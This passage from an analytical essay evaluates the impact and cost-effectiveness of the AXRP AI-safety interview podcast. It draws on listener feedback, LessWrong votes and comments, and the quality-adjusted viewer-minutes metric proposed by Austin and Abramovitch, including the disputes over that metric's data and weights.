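People decide for themselves whether to answer such a survey, and those who like a show are more willing to spend time helping its host. The answers also can't show what effect the podcast had unless Filan compares these listeners with similar people who had never heard it. The ratings he sent the Long-Term Future Fund with his second application did compare AXRP with other alignment resources, but people tend to think well of resources they chose to use.

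Listeners can also email him or leave anonymous feedback about the last episode they heard, according to AXRP's support page. This is a good way to learn that the sound was poor or that a question needed a follow-up, but it is less useful for learning about effects on research or careers, which may take months to appear and may not result from a single episode.

### Votes and comments on LessWrong

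Some of the audience votes and comments on the transcripts on LessWrong. The site shows points and comment counts for 56 interviews released up to January 2026. Points come from readers' votes, and established users' votes count for more. The median interview has 22 points, and 33 of the 56 have no comments.

Discussion on LessWrong became rarer as downloads rose. The ten interviews from 2021 have 42 comments in total, the eight from 2023 have 17, and the twelve from 2025 have one. Five of the 2025 interviews were short, which may explain part of the fall, but the seven full-length ones received only that one comment. Most of the newer listeners evidently don't discuss episodes on LessWrong.

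The most downloaded interviews are also not always the highest-scoring on LessWrong. Christiano's had by far the most downloads of 2021, but it scored 38 points and got no comments there. Scott Garrabrant's interview on finite factored sets scored 59 points, the most of any that year, but had at most 478 downloads in its first month.

The votes on LessWrong do not support the obvious criticism that AXRP is too long and too technical. Daniel Murfet's interview on singular learning theory has the highest score, 72, and Garrabrant's is third. Four interviews about governance, law and AI-enabled coups, which require much less mathematics, have between 11 and 14 points. The full-length interviews have a median of 25 points, against 12 for the nine short ones. The highest-scoring short interview, Jesse Hoogland's 18 minutes on singular learning theory, has 34 points, less than half of Murfet's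 score.

These votes are weak evidence about anyone else. LessWrong readers have chosen a site where long technical posts are normal, and a beginner who gave up after ten minutes probably wouldn't have voted. Filan has tried at least one less demanding format. In February 2023, 18 days after his interview with Neel Nanda, he posted an animated video of Nanda explaining what mechanistic interpretability is. The video has 24 points and seven comments, while the interview, which lasts almost four hours, has 45 points and no comments.

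### Reports of learning something

One listener wrote under the Garrabrant interview that they finally understood finite factored sets. The word "finally" suggests they had already tried other explanations, and Garrabrant's earlier talk was one they could have tried. The comment is direct evidence that the podcast can help people learn, but it comes from only one person, and people can feel they understand a mathematical theory without being able to use it.

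People seem to have studied Vanessa Kosoy's first interview, on infra-Bayesianism, more closely than most. Filan posted the transcript on March 10, 2021. Twelve days later Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, invited people to watch and discuss the interview together. His post has 45 comments, almost half as many as all 56 transcripts have combined. Some participants may have been newcomers and others researchers deciding whether Kosoy's approach deserved their attention, so the event could be evidence for either the learning route or the informing one. The number of comments doesn't show whether participants understood the interview, since a confusing one can also produce a long discussion.

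Oliver Habryka also passed on second-hand praise of the interview as an introduction to Kosoy's work. His report is not fully independent of the watch party, because he and Pace worked together on LessWrong and could have heard the same opinion from the same people. Still, both concern an unusually difficult theory with few good introductions, where a patient interviewer should be most useful. Kosoy's second interview has ten comments, also well above average.

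None of these reports is about someone entering AI safety because of AXRP. The closest evidence is about a different creator, Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety. Marcus Abramovitch, who helps choose projects for the funding site Manifund, asked people to name AI safety communicators. Nearly everyone thought of Miles first, and a few said they had careers in AI safety at least partly because of his videos.

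### Minutes of attention per dollar

Abramovitch was collecting data for a rare public attempt to compare AI safety channels by what they achieve for their cost. In September 2025, Austin and Abramovitch proposed measuring them in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM):

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

Dividing by the cost in dollars gives a channel's cost-effectiveness. The first three terms estimate how many minutes people spent watching. The other three are weights:

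- Audience quality is 1 for a random sample of humanity and higher for people with more influence, more resources or an important career decision ahead of them. Abramovitch expected it usually to be between 0.1 and 100.
- Fidelity covers how important the message is and how well it gets across. An average Miles video scores 1. If two minutes of another video are worth one of his, that video scores 0.5.
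- Alignment of message runs from -1 to 1, depending on how close the message is to the one that the person doing the scoring most wants viewers to hear.

To estimate costs, Abramovitch added a market salary for creators who had worked unpaid and subtracted income from advertisements and sponsors. He found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. For comparison, he calculated that paying people the global average income to watch videos would buy 10 unweighted minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8. The most cost-effective creators earned money from their content or made polished videos five to 30 minutes long, while long podcasts did less well.

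AXRP's numbers can illustrate the formula, although the result is not a score from Austin and Abramovitch. If each of the 1,768 average downloads in 2023 was one listener who finished an episode of the median length, 107 minutes, the total would be about 189,000 minutes. If the episode cost $2,489, the reported rate for the 2024 grant, that would be about 76 minutes per dollar.

Based on conversations with creators, Abramovitch assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video. Michaël Trazzi, an interviewer and video maker whose channels were in the comparison, commented that this was too optimistic for podcasts, since viewers watched an average of 12% of his most popular ones. The table uses both percentages and two combined weights that Trazzi discussed, 0.2 for his own YouTube channel and 12 for Miles's.

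| Share heard | Minutes per dollar | QAVM per dollar at a weight of 0.2 | QAVM per dollar at a weight of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 9 | 2 | 109 |
| 33% | 25 | 5 | 301 |
| 100% | 76 | 15 | 912 |

Raising the share heard from 12% to 33% makes AXRP look almost three times better, while raising the weight from 0.2 to 12 makes it look 60 times better. If 33% is heard, a weight of 12 would put AXRP level with the best channels, and a weight of 0.2 would put it below paying strangers to listen. The download figures are therefore of little use for judging AXRP's value until somebody decides how much an AXRP listener's attention is worth.

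The other inputs are uncertain too. Both percentages come from video, and people who listen while walking or driving may hear more of an episode. The host of *The Cognitive Revolution*, another AI interview show, told Abramovitch that he thought his audio-only audience was more engaged. But the grant may have paid Filan less than a market salary, and adding the difference to the cost would lower every figure in the table.

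### Disputes about the method

Trazzi objected to the data as well as the weights. He said that Abramovitch had greatly undercounted the viewing time of his short videos and had listed their cost as $24,000 instead of $8,000. With his corrections, their score rose from 18 to 389 QAVM per dollar. He also said that the 17 million views Abramovitch credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were the total for the institute's whole channel, and that the podcast had about one million. Errors of this size could change the ranking completely. Abramovitch had described the results as early, asked for corrections and invited readers to put their own values into his spreadsheet.

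The weights are harder to correct. Trazzi pointed out that he had shared one of his interviews with *The Cognitive Revolution*, which had a much higher quality score than his own channel, so the same conversation would be worth more there than on his. This is reasonable if the audience of *The Cognitive Revolution* is more influential, but somebody would have to find out who is in each audience. Abramovitch had raised Miles's audience weight after hearing people credit the videos with their careers. Trazzi thought people named Miles mainly because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber. If so, a newer or less famous show would score lower partly because fewer people think of it when asked.

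Attention also doesn't show whether a podcast changed what its audience does. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called lucia wrote that behaviour change was the hardest thing to measure, and suggested counting clicks to career advice, surveying viewers after a video and asking creators whether more people had offered to help. AXRP could do all of this cheaply. In the original article, Abramovitch wrote that he had started with communications because the data were easiest to get, and that he did not think the results should cause large shifts in funding.

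Better-funded projects also have difficulty measuring their impact. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, spent about $126,000, including staff time, on one video for its channel AI in Context. That is more than all known grants to AXRP combined. In a discussion under *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two*, the team said it had not worked out an end metric, and so "we don't know how much impact we're having".

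Another problem is that the formula counts the last minute of a two-hour interview as much as the first. Abramovitch defined fidelity as an average over all the minutes watched, so he could give a lower score to an episode whose second hour added little. But the value of that hour depends on the listener. A newcomer may have the main idea after 30 minutes, while a researcher who already knows it may care most about a later exchange in which the guest admits what doesn't work.

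### Reach and a specialist audience

A few listeners could account for most of the good that a show like AXRP does, and Filan does not promise on its website to reach many people. Suppose a grantmaker deciding whether to fund a difficult project has an audience weight of 1,000 and everyone else has a weight of 1. If the grantmaker hears all 107 minutes, that is worth 107,000 QAVM. The whole audience in the 33% illustration, at a weight of 1, is worth only about 62,000.

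Austin and Abramovitch disagreed about a similar question when they discussed Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews prominent people about AI and many other subjects. Austin wanted to include his channel because it reaches important people, but Abramovitch thought too few of the videos were about AI safety. By contrast, almost every AXRP episode is about AI safety and the audience is small, so its score would depend heavily on how many listeners can use what they hear.

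For researchers, time saved may be a better measure than minutes watched. At Adam Gleave's rate of $50 an hour, an episode costing $2,489 would pay for itself if about one in 35 of an episode's average downloads in 2023 saved a researcher an hour beyond the time spent listening. Download figures can't show whether that many listeners are researchers, so Filan's survey questions about careers are more relevant to the show's value than another doubling of its downloads.
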